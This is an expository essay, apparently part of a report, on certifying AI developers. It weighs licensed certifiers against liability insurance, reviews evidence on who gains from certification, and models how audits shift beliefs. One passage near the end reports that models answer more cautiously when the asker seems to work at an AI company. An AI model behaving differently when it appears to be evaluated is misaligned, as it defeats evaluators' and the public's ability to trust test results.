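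He argues that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. A certifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that shops around will find a lenient one. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. The government could revoke the licences of lenient certifiers, but a government with the expertise to recognize them would have much less need for certifiers.

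Supporters of licensed certifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose tests manufacturers now pay for. Weil replies that this works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might injure, so they want strict testing. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who aren't customers. If an AI system attacks a company that has never used it, the developer and its customers may not suffer, so customers have less reason to insist on a strict certifier.

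Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation for licensed certifiers, argues for them in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It says the scheme keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate and gives developers a trusted signal. But separating them doesn't answer Weil's objection, because the builder may still choose the tester.

Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk pays for the harm, and one that overestimates it loses the client, so insurers profit from being accurate. An insurer could hire the same experts as a certifier, or pay an independent evaluator who would answer to the insurer instead of the developer. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. Weil's model is car insurance, where insurers fund an institute that rates the safety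 of cars because they pay for the crashes.

Insurance can also encourage precautions that protect other people. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street has good reason to.

Weil concedes that insurance would not work for the worst catastrophes. The losses would bankrupt any insurer, so it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. For these risks he would require insurers to publish their assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep direct government oversight. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* makes the more basic objection that insurers can't see which AI models their clients run or whether the clients really have the safeguards they claim.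 Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what clients claim about their safeguards. Weil answers that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellite launches, and could charge more when a developer is hard to assess.

Under Weil's plan, a developer would still choose its insurer, but the insurer would pay for being too lenient. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would instead have a shared fund select and pay assessors. This fits Farhi and colleagues' conclusion that the problem starts with who chooses the certifier. But the fund would lose nothing directly if an assessor made a mistake, so it would need some other reason to choose good ones.

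### When a certifier's own reputation keeps it honest

The main defence of letting firms choose and pay their own certifiers is that no firm will pay for a certificate that buyers don't believe. Weil accepts that certifiers have some reason to be strict, because they fear losing their reputation, but expects pressure from developers to outweigh it.

Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, show that concern for reputation can make a certifier more or less accurate. Good sellers want an accurate certifier, while bad sellers want one that buyers trust but that might miss their faults. A certifier that earns a fixed fee from each applicant wants both kinds of seller as customers.

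Suppose 40% of sellers have a good product, worth 1 to buyers, and the rest have a worthless one. Applying for a certificate costs 0.1, and good products always pass. Each owner of a good product will sell only if the price minus the fee is at least some minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If buyers couldn't rely on a certifier, nothing would sell. The table shows what happens, for every hundred sellers, as the certifier catches more of the bad products.

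| Share of bad products caught | Price of a certified product | Good sellers who apply | All sellers who apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No sales | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 12 | 72 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 22 | 82 |
| 85% | 0.74 | 26 | 86 |
| 88% | 0.83 | 29 | 78 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 36 | 36 |

More good products reach the market as the certifier becomes more accurate, but the certifier earns the most when it catches about 85% of the bad ones. Above that point its income falls, because bad sellers are too likely to fail and stop applying. A certifier with a poor reputation therefore gains by becoming stricter, while one with an excellent reputation gains by becoming less strict.

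Competition between certifiers can make certificates more accurate or less accurate. If each seller can use only one certifier, the good sellers choose the most accurate one and the bad sellers follow, to pass as good ones. A certifier then has more reason to be strict. If sellers can hold several certificates cheaply, they get all of them, and the certifiers share the same customers instead of competing for them. A second opinion makes it more likely that someone will catch a bad product, so each certifier has to be more lenient to keep the bad sellers applying. Bond issuers commonly get more than one rating, and Shapiro and Vu cite evidence that bond ratings became less accurate when competition between agencies increased.

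The model also assumes that everyone eventually learns whether a certified product was good, so a certifier's mistakes damage its reputation. Buyers of AI systems may not find out for years. Suppose a certifier has wrongly passed ten developers with poor security, and each has a 2% chance a year of a visible failure. The chance that none of these mistakes comes to light within five years is then 36%.

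## Evidence from established markets on who gains from certification

The studies of privacy seals and graded Pokémon cards show which sellers had a certificate, but not what the same sellers would have earned without one. To find out who gains, researchers need cases where a certificate appears or disappears while the seller and the product stay the same. Several studies come close, and most also measure how well regarded the seller already was or how hard it was to judge quality.

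The four views predict different results. If a certificate substitutes for reputation, it should help a firm less as the firm's record grows, but never harm it. If the best firms countersignal, a certificate should make buyers think less of them. If buyers take the lack of a certificate as a bad sign, they should think less of a firm that could get one but hasn't. If a certifier is too lenient, its certificate should help firms little until the certifier tightens its standard.

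### A badge that comes and goes

In September 2009 eBay introduced a badge for its "Top Rated Sellers". To qualify on the British site, a seller needed at least 100 sales or £2,000 in revenue over the previous year, 98% positive feedback, an average of 4.6 out of 5 on ratings of service such as prompt postage, and very few ratings of 1 or 2. Buyers could see a seller's averages but not how many individual sales had gone badly, so the badge gave them new information. eBay checked every seller on the 20th of each month, then added the badge to all of a seller's listings or removed it from all of them at once.

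Elfenbein and colleagues used these sudden changes by looking for cases where the same seller had listed the same item under the same title, sometimes with the badge and sometimes without. They found about 16 million such listings, from nearly 23,000 sellers in more than 8,000 product categories. In about 14 million of them the price was also identical.

About 27% of the eBay listings without a badge ended in a sale. The badge raised the chance of a sale by 2.2 percentage points, partly because eBay ranked badge holders higher in its search results. After Elfenbein and colleagues allowed for how often each listing had appeared in searches, the gain was 1.8 points, a relative increase of about 7%. For a typical £14 item, a seller with the badge could charge about 89p more and still be as likely to sell it. They estimate that the badge brought sellers an extra £26.8 million in its first year,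 or roughly £1,110 for each seller who held it.

Sellers with shorter records, and so lower feedback scores, gained more. The estimates of Elfenbein and colleagues imply the following gains in the chance of a sale.

| Seller's feedback score | Gain from the badge, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 |

This supports the substitution view, but the decline is much more gradual than in the earlier inspector example, where a hundred sales cut the inspector's influence by nine tenths. On eBay, a seller with a score of 10,000 still gains half as much from certification as a seller with a score of 100.

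The likely reason is that feedback contains little information about what the badge certifies. In Hui, Saeedi and colleagues' study of the American site, the average seller has 99.3% positive ratings and the median seller has 100%. In the British data, the correlation between holding the badge and a seller's public ratings was only 0.12 to 0.15.

### Why a rare badge is worth more

The badge also helped sellers more where fewer of them had it. In categories where 14% of listings carried the badge, it raised the chance of a sale by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points where 31% did. This fits poorly with the view that buyers treat a missing badge as a bad sign, since one might expect its absence to hurt a seller more when many rivals have one. In an earlier draft, Elfenbein and colleagues recognised that the badge's effect could either grow or shrink as more sellers had it,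 and used the data to find out which.

Which effect is larger depends on why the badge is common. Suppose good sellers complete 99% of their sales properly and bad ones 89%. eBay identifies some of the good sellers and gives them a badge, and buyers have no other information about sellers. A seller's gain from the badge is the difference between the reliability buyers expect with it and without it.

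| Sellers who are good | Good sellers whom eBay spots | Sellers with a badge | Expected reliability without a badge | Gain from a badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 90.8% | 8.2 points |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 93.3% | 5.7 points |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 94.3% | 4.7 points |

Badges may be common because most sellers are good, in which case buyers don't worry much about a seller without one and the badge is worth less. They may also be common because eBay has identified more of the good sellers, which leaves worse sellers without a badge and makes it worth more. The eBay pattern fits the first explanation, which is plausible because the criteria were the same in every category while some goods were harder to sell without complaints. The pattern doesn't show that a missing certificate is harmless in a market where almost every good firm has one, because fewer than a third of listings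 carried the badge even in the categories where it was most common.

Elfenbein and colleagues also found that the badge was more valuable in more competitive categories. They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of sellers' squared market shares. The badge was almost twice as valuable when competition was equivalent to having about 85 equal-sized sellers as when it was equivalent to having about 16. That estimate used the logarithm of the index, and with the raw index the difference was only 10%. None of the four views predicts an effect of competition, but Elfenbein and colleagues' model gives a simple reason for it. If the badge moves a fixed number of customers to a seller, the proportional gain is larger for a seller that started with few.

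Some of the gain came at the expense of other sellers. When the share of listings with a badge rose by 10 percentage points, sellers without a badge became 0.4 percentage points less likely to make a sale. Sellers who already had a badge lost more, about 0.7 points. If the main cause had been buyers thinking less of sellers without a badge, those sellers should have lost more than the others. The result looks more like competition among well-regarded sellers.

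### What the eBay comparison leaves out

A seller gains a badge after a run of good sales, and whatever caused that run might also attract buyers. Elfenbein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the ten days before and after each change in badge status. They found a gain of about 8%, and no average change in sellers' prices after a badge appeared. These results make it hard to attribute the gain to a gradual improvement in the seller's business.

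Sellers needed a year of good trading to qualify, so the study can't measure what a certificate does for a complete newcomer. The median seller in the sample had a feedback score of 1,562. The sample also excludes sellers whose status never changed, most of whom had earned the badge at the start and kept it. These were probably the most reliable sellers on the site, and the ones for whom countersignalling would matter most.

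Elfenbein and colleagues mention similar findings from other markets. Xiao (2010) found that certification did little to raise demand for childcare where providers already supplied other information about quality. Luca (2011) found that changes in Yelp ratings hardly affected the sales of chain restaurants, whose customers know the brand. Roberts (2011), however, found that a warranty programme for tractors sold online could not replace a seller's reputation.

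### When eBay tightened its criteria

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) studied the replacement of the "Powerseller" badge with the Top Rated badge on eBay's American site. The old badge depended largely on sales volume, and a senior director at eBay told the researchers that buyers had mistaken it for an endorsement. The new badge added a limit on complaints, which only eBay could see. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%.

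A stricter badge changes what buyers think of sellers both with and without it. In the countersignalling example, high, middling and low firms sell products worth 1, 0.7 and nothing. Suppose there are equal numbers of each. If high and middling firms both have the badge, buyers pay 0.85 for a product with the badge and nothing for one without. If only high firms can earn it, buyers pay 1 for a product with the badge and 0.35 for one without.

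| Type of firm | Price under the lenient badge | Price under the strict badge |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.85 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Low | 0 | 0.35 |

When a badge becomes harder to earn, high-quality firms gain because middling firms no longer have it too, and low-quality firms gain because buyers can't tell them from the middling firms that have lost it. Some middling firms may work harder to get the badge back. Hui and colleagues' model adds this choice of effort and the decision to enter the market, and predicts more new sellers at the top and bottom of the quality range and fewer in the middle.

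To test the model, they applied the new criteria to the sellers who held the old badge and calculated what share would lose it in each of about 400 product categories. That share ranged from under 10% to as much as 50%. They then compared changes in the more affected categories with changes in the less affected ones over the same months.

Prices moved much as the model predicts. Hui and colleagues divided each item's price by the average price of the same product and compared the three months before the change with the three months after. Relative to sellers who never had a badge, those who kept one gained 2.7 percentage points and those who lost one fell by 3.3 points. The largest gain, 5.9 points, went to the 4% of sellers who met the new criteria but had not had the old badge. An earlier draft, *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, also found that these newly certified sellers had the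 largest growth in market share.

Sellers who never had a badge also raised their prices, by 2.7 points over the three months. This is the best evidence in the study that buyers judge a seller without a certificate by the other sellers who lack one, because nothing had changed about these sellers except which others also lacked a badge. The evidence is weak, though, because the increase was not statistically significant one month after the change, and eBay altered its search rankings and selling procedures at the same time.

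The results on new sellers are mixed. A category with a 10% larger loss of badge holders attracted about 1.2% more entrants in the first three months, compared with 3% in the earlier draft, and the effect disappeared after six months. The average quality of entrants rose and stayed higher for at least a year. Entrants of the highest quality improved significantly, as the model predicts, but the estimates for those of the lowest quality were not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary by the American Economic Association, Hui says that a stricter badge also brings in more very low-quality sellers, a claim the theory supports more clearly than these estimates do.

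About 87% of the entrants already sold on eBay and were moving into a new category, and the more affected categories drew more sellers who had earned a badge elsewhere. The study is therefore clearer evidence that a certificate helps firms carry a good reputation from one market to another than that it helps newcomers.

Losing a badge led some sellers to improve. Those who won it back within three months provided better service after the change, while those who remained without one showed no significant improvement in the first six months. Hui and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened six months or a year earlier, which makes it less likely that the affected categories were already following a different trend. But the new badge also came with a 20% discount on eBay's fees and better search positions, so the price changes don't measure the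 value of information alone.

Who benefits from certification also depends on what the certificate measures. In 2016 eBay removed most customer reports from its criteria for certifying sellers and added direct measures of what sellers do. Hui, Jin and Liu, in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that sellers improved on the new measures but sales became more concentrated among large sellers, especially in categories where customers were more critical. This suggests that a certificate won't necessarily help small firms catch up.

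### ISO 9000 and buyers who know little about suppliers

A plant must have an outside body check its quality-management procedures to earn an ISO 9000 certificate, so certification might improve the plant as well as reassure buyers. To separate these effects, Terlaak and King (2006), in *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed American manufacturing plants over 11 years. They found that plants grew faster after certification and improvements in their operations did not account for the growth.

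The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to get information about suppliers. This supports the part of the substitution view that depends on uncertainty about quality. It is weaker evidence about prior reputation, since buyers can be unsure about suppliers they expect to be good.

The main difficulty is that plants choose when to certify. A plant that expects a large new contract may apply because the customer requires it, and would then grow after certification even if no other buyer cared. Comparing the same plant before and after certification removes fixed differences between plants but does not solve this timing problem. Among publicly listed firms, financial performance improved abnormally after a first ISO 9000 certificate, but the size and timing of the improvement depended on which uncertified firms they were compared with.

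### A prestigious appointment and old research papers

An honour can work like a certificate when a committee of experts picks out a person whose work others find hard to judge. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that honours mostly help people who are already eminent. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse that says those who have will receive more. Under this effect, new recognition would add most to the strongest reputations, which is the opposite of substitution.

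Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, tested this with appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds leading biomedical researchers. Merton had pointed out that the French Academy has only 40 seats, so whoever would have taken the 41st may be as good as the members but lacks their prestige. To find scientists in that position, Azoulay and colleagues paired papers by winners with very similar papers by close contenders who missed out, and compared how often other researchers cited the papers before and after the appointment.

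The study used only papers that the winners had published before they were appointed. The institute's money could not have improved those papers, so any extra citations had to come from a change in how other scientists saw the work. The study also matched the papers with others that had similar earlier citation trends, in case the committee had chosen people whose work was already gaining citations.

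The appointment raised citations, but the effect was small and short-lived. It was larger for papers that appeared in less influential journals, covered new areas of science, or combined several fields, where readers had less information for judging quality. It was also larger for scientists who were less prominent when the institute chose them, because their status had more room to rise. Both results support substitution and go against the Matthew effect.

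Unlike the ISO 9000 study, this one measures uncertainty about a product separately from its producer's standing. By uncertainty, it means that people don't know what range of quality to expect, not that quality varies widely around a known average. Azoulay and colleagues say this is the usual meaning in research on status. Readers of a paper in a new field may not know what range to expect, and the formula for weighing an inspector's report against a prior doesn't directly apply to them.

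When Azoulay and colleagues controlled for the quality of the scientist but not of each paper, the appointment seemed to have a fairly large effect, which shrank considerably once they matched the papers themselves. A study that compares certified and uncertified firms without comparing their products may exaggerate the value of a certificate in the same way. Even the smaller effect may partly reflect publicity from the appointment, since some researchers may have cited the old papers because they had just discovered them, not because they thought better of them.

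### Companies that could drop their audit

Most sizeable British private companies once had to have an annual audit. In 2004 the government raised the turnover limit for exemption from £1 million to £5.6 million, so many of them could now choose whether to be audited. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, compared how credit ratings changed at companies that kept their audit and at those that dropped it.

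Ratings rose for the companies that kept the audit. They received the same assurance as before, so the only new information was that they had chosen to pay for it. Ratings fell for the companies that dropped the audit, but this decline is harder to interpret, because lenders lost the auditor's assurance and also learned that the company didn't want an audit.

Suppose the law requires a thousand companies to have an audit, and half of them are good credit risks. Lenders can't learn anything from whether a company has an audit, so they give each one a probability of 0.5 of being a good risk. When audits become optional, 70% of the good companies and 30% of the bad ones keep theirs. Of the 500 companies that keep their audits, 350 are good, so lenders raise their estimate for this group to 0.7 and lower it to 0.3 for the other 500. The companies are the same and auditors have reported nothing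 new, so the estimates change only because lenders can see which companies chose to be audited.

This is the clearest support in these studies for the view that going without certification looks bad. Many companies still went without an audit and accepted the consequences, so the unravelling was incomplete, as the models with a fee predict. But the result has other possible explanations. A company running short of money may drop its audit to save the fee, and its rating would have fallen anyway. Credit ratings are also only one measure of what lenders believe, and an agency might reward audited accounts automatically, without inferring anything about why the company has them.

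### Comparing the results

| Study | Who gained most | View it fits best | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elfenbein and colleagues, badge on eBay's British site | Sellers with short records, few certified rivals and many competitors | Substitution | Leaves out newcomers and the steadiest sellers |
| Hui and colleagues, stricter badge on eBay's American site | Sellers who met the stricter standard, especially those new to the badge | A lenient certificate means little | eBay changed its search rankings and fees at the same time |
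| Terlaak and King, ISO 9000 | Plants whose buyers found it hard to learn about suppliers | Substitution, through uncertainty | Plants choose when to certify |
| Azoulay and colleagues, scientific appointments | Papers of uncertain quality and less prominent scientists | Substitution | Publicity may explain some citations |
| Lennox and Pittman, British audits | Companies that kept an audit they could have dropped | Silence looks bad | Weak companies may drop audits to save money |

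The studies measure different outcomes, so their effects can't be ranked by size. A 7% better chance of selling an item on eBay can't be compared with a change in credit ratings or citations. It is easier to compare who gained, and three of the five studies found larger gains where outsiders knew less.

### Telling substitution from countersignalling

Substitution and countersignalling both predict that well-regarded firms will certify less often, but only a countersignalling firm would refuse a free certificate. Reputable sellers of Pokémon cards get them graded less often, but grading costs money, so this doesn't show which explanation is right. Arizona's restaurant grades are a better test because they are free, and the cleanest kitchens there did decline grades slightly more often than those with a few minor violations.

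The eBay badge is also free, and sellers with long records still gained from it. In the 2013 draft by Elfenbein and colleagues, the badge raised the chance of a sale by 5% for the quarter of sellers with the highest feedback scores, compared with 8% for the quarter with the lowest. Buyers evidently did not take the badge as a sign that a seller was only average. This counts against countersignalling in this market, but it doesn't test whether it could happen elsewhere. eBay awards the badge to every seller who meets its criteria, so buyers have no reason to think that an excellent seller turned it down. The same is true of the scientists, since nobody would take the lack of an appointment as a sign of excellence.

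British companies could choose whether to be audited, and many had years of payment records that lenders could check, so an excellent company might have hoped to show confidence by dropping its audit. Ratings fell on average among companies that dropped theirs, but some strong companies may have lost nothing. The average would also be a poor guide to later years. A countersignal depends on lenders expecting excellent companies to go without an audit, and they had no reason to expect this when the law changed because they had only ever seen these companies with one.

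A sharper test would group the companies by their credit history before the change and, within each group, compare those that dropped the audit with those that kept it. Substitution predicts that the penalty for dropping the audit shrinks towards zero as credit history improves. Countersignalling predicts that, among the companies with the best histories, those that dropped the audit have higher ratings than those that kept it.

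## Whether audiences share a starting belief about a developer

Lenders who see the same credit history should start from roughly the same belief about a company. In the models behind the four views, the firm and its whole audience share a single starting belief, and every later difference comes from something that one side has seen and the other hasn't. This assumption is probably close enough for trading cards, but it is harder to accept for AI developers, since a developer's staff and its critics can read the same published evaluations and still disagree about whether its models are safe.

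### The common prior assumption

The common prior assumption in economics is that all parties begin with the same probabilities and differ only in the information they later receive. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued for it in the late 1960s. His reason, as given in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), is that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

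In the running example, a "prior" is what an audience believes just before it sees a certificate, whereas Harsanyi's priors are beliefs held before anyone has learned anything. A customer who has read bad press about a developer might start at 0.1, and one who hasn't might start at 0.5. This difference doesn't violate the assumption, which requires only that the two would have agreed if they had read the same things.

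Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, lists signalling among the branches of economics that rely on the assumption of a shared starting belief, and remarks that anyone who writes "let p be the probability of" something has already made that assumption. In the running example, half of all firms are good, and customers and a firm with no private information about itself both put the probability that it is good at 0.5. The uninformed firm expects no average gain from the test only because it and its customers start from the same belief.

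Whether customers and a developer share a prior also determines how much customers can learn from the developer's confidence. Suppose customers give the developer a 0.5 chance of being good, while the developer gives itself 0.9. Under a common prior, the developer must have seen favourable evidence. If half of all developers have private evidence that puts them at 0.9, and the other half have evidence that puts them at 0.1, only the first half apply for the test at a fee of $70. An application alone then raises customers' belief to 0.9, and a pass raises it to 0.96. If confidence instead reflects only temperament and is unrelated to quality, customers learn from an application only that the developer is an optimist. Their belief stays at 0.5 until the result arrives, and a pass raises it to 0.75.

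### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

His example is a coin that two people know nothing about, so they think every possible bias equally likely. One sees it land heads once and the other sees it land tails once, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has seen several tosses and doesn't know how many the other saw, a single exchange may not bring them to agreement, because three heads and a tail lead to the same 2/3 as one head. The theorem implies that they would keep revising and announcing their numbers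 until the numbers matched.

Two people with the same starting beliefs can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. Suppose Ann and Bob both start out believing that four cases are equally likely, and the event happens in cases 1 and 4. Ann can tell only whether the case is one of the first two, and Bob can tell only whether it is case 4. In case 1, Ann gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can still differ because Bob isn't sure that Ann knows his number. He can't rule out case 3, where Ann wouldn't know whether his number was 1/3 or 1.

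Suppose a developer announces that it is 90% sure its safeguards are good, and a critic announces 10%. If they share a prior and trust each other's honesty and reasoning, each should treat the other's number as evidence, and the gap should close before any audit. Public disagreements about AI safety rarely end this way. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, thought perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption was that it rules out public disagreement between rational people, which seems to be common.

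Aumann had already granted that his result might be evidence against common priors, but not conclusive evidence. People can respect each other's judgement and still suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may also disregard information because it is unpleasant. A critic who thinks that engineers overlook the faults of their own product will discount their 90% even if the critic and the engineers share a prior.

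Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* describes another way that people can disagree despite Aumann's theorem. Aumann's proof assumes that people share a prior and that everyone knows what it is, knows that everyone updates on it by Bayes' rule, knows that everyone else knows this, and so on. The usual argument for common priors supports only the claim that rational people share a prior, not that they know they do. A developer and a critic could therefore share a prior and still disagree in public for years, because the critic suspects that the developer's 90% estimate reflects an optimistic prior rather than test results that outsiders haven't seen.

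Public disagreement alone therefore doesn't refute the assumption of a shared starting belief. But a critic who can't tell evidence from optimism will treat the developer as though its prior were different, and a certificate has to persuade that critic given what the critic already believes.

### Whether there was ever a starting point

Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) criticizes the assumption of a common prior on different grounds. Gul distinguishes two readings of a model in which people hold priors and then receive information. On one reading, the model only describes what people believe now, about the world and about each other's beliefs. The earlier stage is then meaningless, and so is the claim that everyone began it with the same probabilities. On the other reading, the earlier stage is real, but Gul argues that this isn't a Bayesian view and that a common prior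 is problematic there too. AI developers illustrate the difficulty, because a company's engineers, its customers and a state regulator never went through a stage in which they all had no information and compared probabilities.

Aumann replied in the same year and, in a line that Lederman quotes, still held that differences in probability should reflect only differences in information. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, tried to meet the objection by restating the assumption in terms of people's actual beliefs, with no earlier stage. Hanson (2006) showed that people who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. For example, an engineer might admit that she trusts her employer partly because the company hires people who are inclined to trust it. That gives her a reason to doubt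 that her trust is much evidence of the company's quality.

The assumption that people share a prior also has a practical defence. Aumann observed in 1987 that economists let people's tastes differ freely but not their probabilities. He thought this reasonable because people ask experts about probabilities but not about what to like, and they criticize wishful thinking. Theories that drop the assumption also predict much less. He gives a game in which one player's winnings are the other's losses and sensible play gives the first player 1. If the players' priors can differ, both can rationally expect to win 3. Hellman notes that defenders often complain that once priors can differ, "anything is possible".

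The complaint applies to certification, because someone who can choose every party's prior can explain any pattern of firms applying or not applying. An explanation that assumes the parties have different priors therefore needs evidence of what those priors are.

### One test, three audiences

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that it is good. It expects to pass the test in the running example with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Its three audiences agree on the test's pass rates but disagree about how likely the developer is to be good, and none of them treats the developer's confidence as evidence.

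| Audience | Belief before the test | Chance of a pass, in its view | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure | Average belief the developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Sceptical | 0.1 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Agrees with the developer | 0.9 | 84% | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

If customers pay $100 multiplied by their belief, the developer expects to gain $15 from the neutral audience, $11 from the sceptical one and nothing from the one that already agrees with it. Each audience expects its own belief to stay the same on average, based on its own estimate of the chance of a pass.

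The developer can expect these gains just by being more optimistic than its audience, even if it knows nothing special about itself, and its optimism may be wrong. If only half of all developers with this much confidence are good, 60% of them will pass, and the neutral audience's belief will still average 0.5. These developers would still buy certificates at any fee below $15, and on average they would lose the whole fee.

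When there are only two types of firm, the developer expects the test to close a fixed share of the gap between its own belief and the audience's. That share is

p(1 − p)(g − b)² ÷ (P(1 − P)),

where p is the audience's belief, g and b are the pass rates of good and bad firms, and P is the chance of a pass in the audience's view. It comes to 38% for the neutral audience and 14% for the sceptical one. The sceptics are further from the developer's view, but they move so much less that the developer expects to gain less from them. The most rewarding audience for this developer starts at about a third, where the expected gain is $18. This is close to the prior at which a pass adds most to a firm's reputation.

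A better test closes more of the gap. If the certifier passed only 10% of bad firms instead of 30%, the developer would expect the neutral audience to reach 0.76 and the sceptical one to reach 0.41. A test that made no errors would close it completely.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general version of this result. When two people start from different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's estimate closer, on average, to the belief he himself started with. One test is more informative than another if adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's. The test that passes 10% of bad firms is more informative than the running test because randomly turning 2.5% of its passes into failures and 22.5% of its failures into passes gives exactly the running test's pass rates.

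The sceptical audience also expects the audit to move the other side's belief towards its own. It expects the developer to pass only 36% of the time, so it expects the developer's confidence in itself to fall from 0.9 to about 0.71. The developer and its critics can therefore both want the same audit.

Both sides also expect the evidence to narrow their disagreement, although a particular result may widen it. The developer's and the neutral audience's beliefs begin 0.4 apart. A pass moves them to 0.96 and 0.75, a gap of 0.21, but a failure moves them to 0.56 and 0.13, a gap of 0.44.

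Che and Kartik used a similar effect in 2009 to explain why a decision-maker might want an adviser who disagrees with her. The adviser works harder to gather evidence because he expects it to move her toward his view.

### Choosing the question

The theorem of Kartik and colleagues requires one side to be consistently more optimistic than the other, meaning that the ratio between the probabilities they assign to each level of quality keeps rising, or keeps falling, as quality improves. This always holds with two levels of quality but can fail with more. When it fails, a developer can gain from a narrow test even if its audience has a higher opinion of it than it has of itself.

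Suppose a product may be worth $0, $50 or $100. Customers give these values probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, so they will pay $55. The developer gives them probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, so it expects an exact test to lower the price to $45 on average. But if a test showed only whether the product is worth $100, customers would pay $100 after a yes and about $36 after a no. The developer thinks a yes has a 40% chance, so it expects an average price of about $61 with this test.

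Alonso and Câmara study firms that can design their own tests in this way. They find conditions under which, for almost every pair of differing priors, a firm can gain from some test, even where it would gain nothing if the prior were shared. A developer that chooses which evaluation to commission can pick the question on which it thinks customers most underrate it. Customers should then ask why it chose that question, with the same scepticism about silence that drives unravelling.

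### When audiences disagree about the certifier

The discussion so far has assumed that all audiences agree about what a pass means. An audience that thinks every firm passes the test won't change its opinion of a developer that passes, whatever that opinion was, though most doubts about certifiers are less extreme.

Suppose the neutral audience thinks there is some chance the test is a rubber stamp that passes everyone, and that otherwise its pass rates are 90% and 30%. The developer knows the test is genuine.

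| Probability that the test passes everyone | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure | Average belief the developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.125 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.125 | 0.47 |

If an audience suspects that a certifier passes everyone, a pass raises its opinion of the developer less, but a failure lowers it just as much, because only a genuine test can produce a failure. A developer that is 90% sure of its own quality expects no gain from being tested when the audience is 60% sure that the certifier passes everyone. If the audience is more suspicious than that, the developer expects to lose from being tested, even if the test is free. The result of Kartik and colleagues doesn't apply here, because their theorem assumes that both sides interpret the evidence in the same way.

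Experts in AI evaluation disagree about what it can show. Krywko interviewed several of them for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that auditors with desks inside a company will make friends there and find it hard to criticize. Jacob Steinhardt leads Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that found that leading models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI company. A pass rate measured by testers may therefore differ from what ordinary users would see. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect anyone to be checking, but Steinhardt objects that sampling can't anticipate problems that haven't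 yet occurred.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (October 2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind two new laws on AI evaluators. She says evaluators have told her they need to be careful about what they say because they want companies to let them back in. If she is right, a published report reflects what the evaluator was willing to publish, so a clean report deserves a smaller likelihood ratio than a clean test result would.

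### Why more audits may not settle it

The standard answer to worries about different priors is that enough evidence will eventually outweigh them. The statistician Leonard Savage often pointed out that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. If he is right, even a sceptical audience should come to recognise a good developer that keeps passing tests, provided everyone knows what the tests mean.

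Suppose the neutral audience sees a 99% chance that the running test is genuine and a 1% chance that it is a rubber stamp. The developer takes the test repeatedly and passes every time.

| Passes in a row | Belief that the developer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

After six passes the audience is nearly convinced that the firm is good. But even a good firm fails the genuine test one time in ten, so it would pass fifty times in a row only about once in two hundred attempts. After fifty passes the audience has begun to suspect the test, and after a hundred its belief about the firm is back at its starting level. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) makes the same point with the example of a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three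 articles there would impress her, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard.

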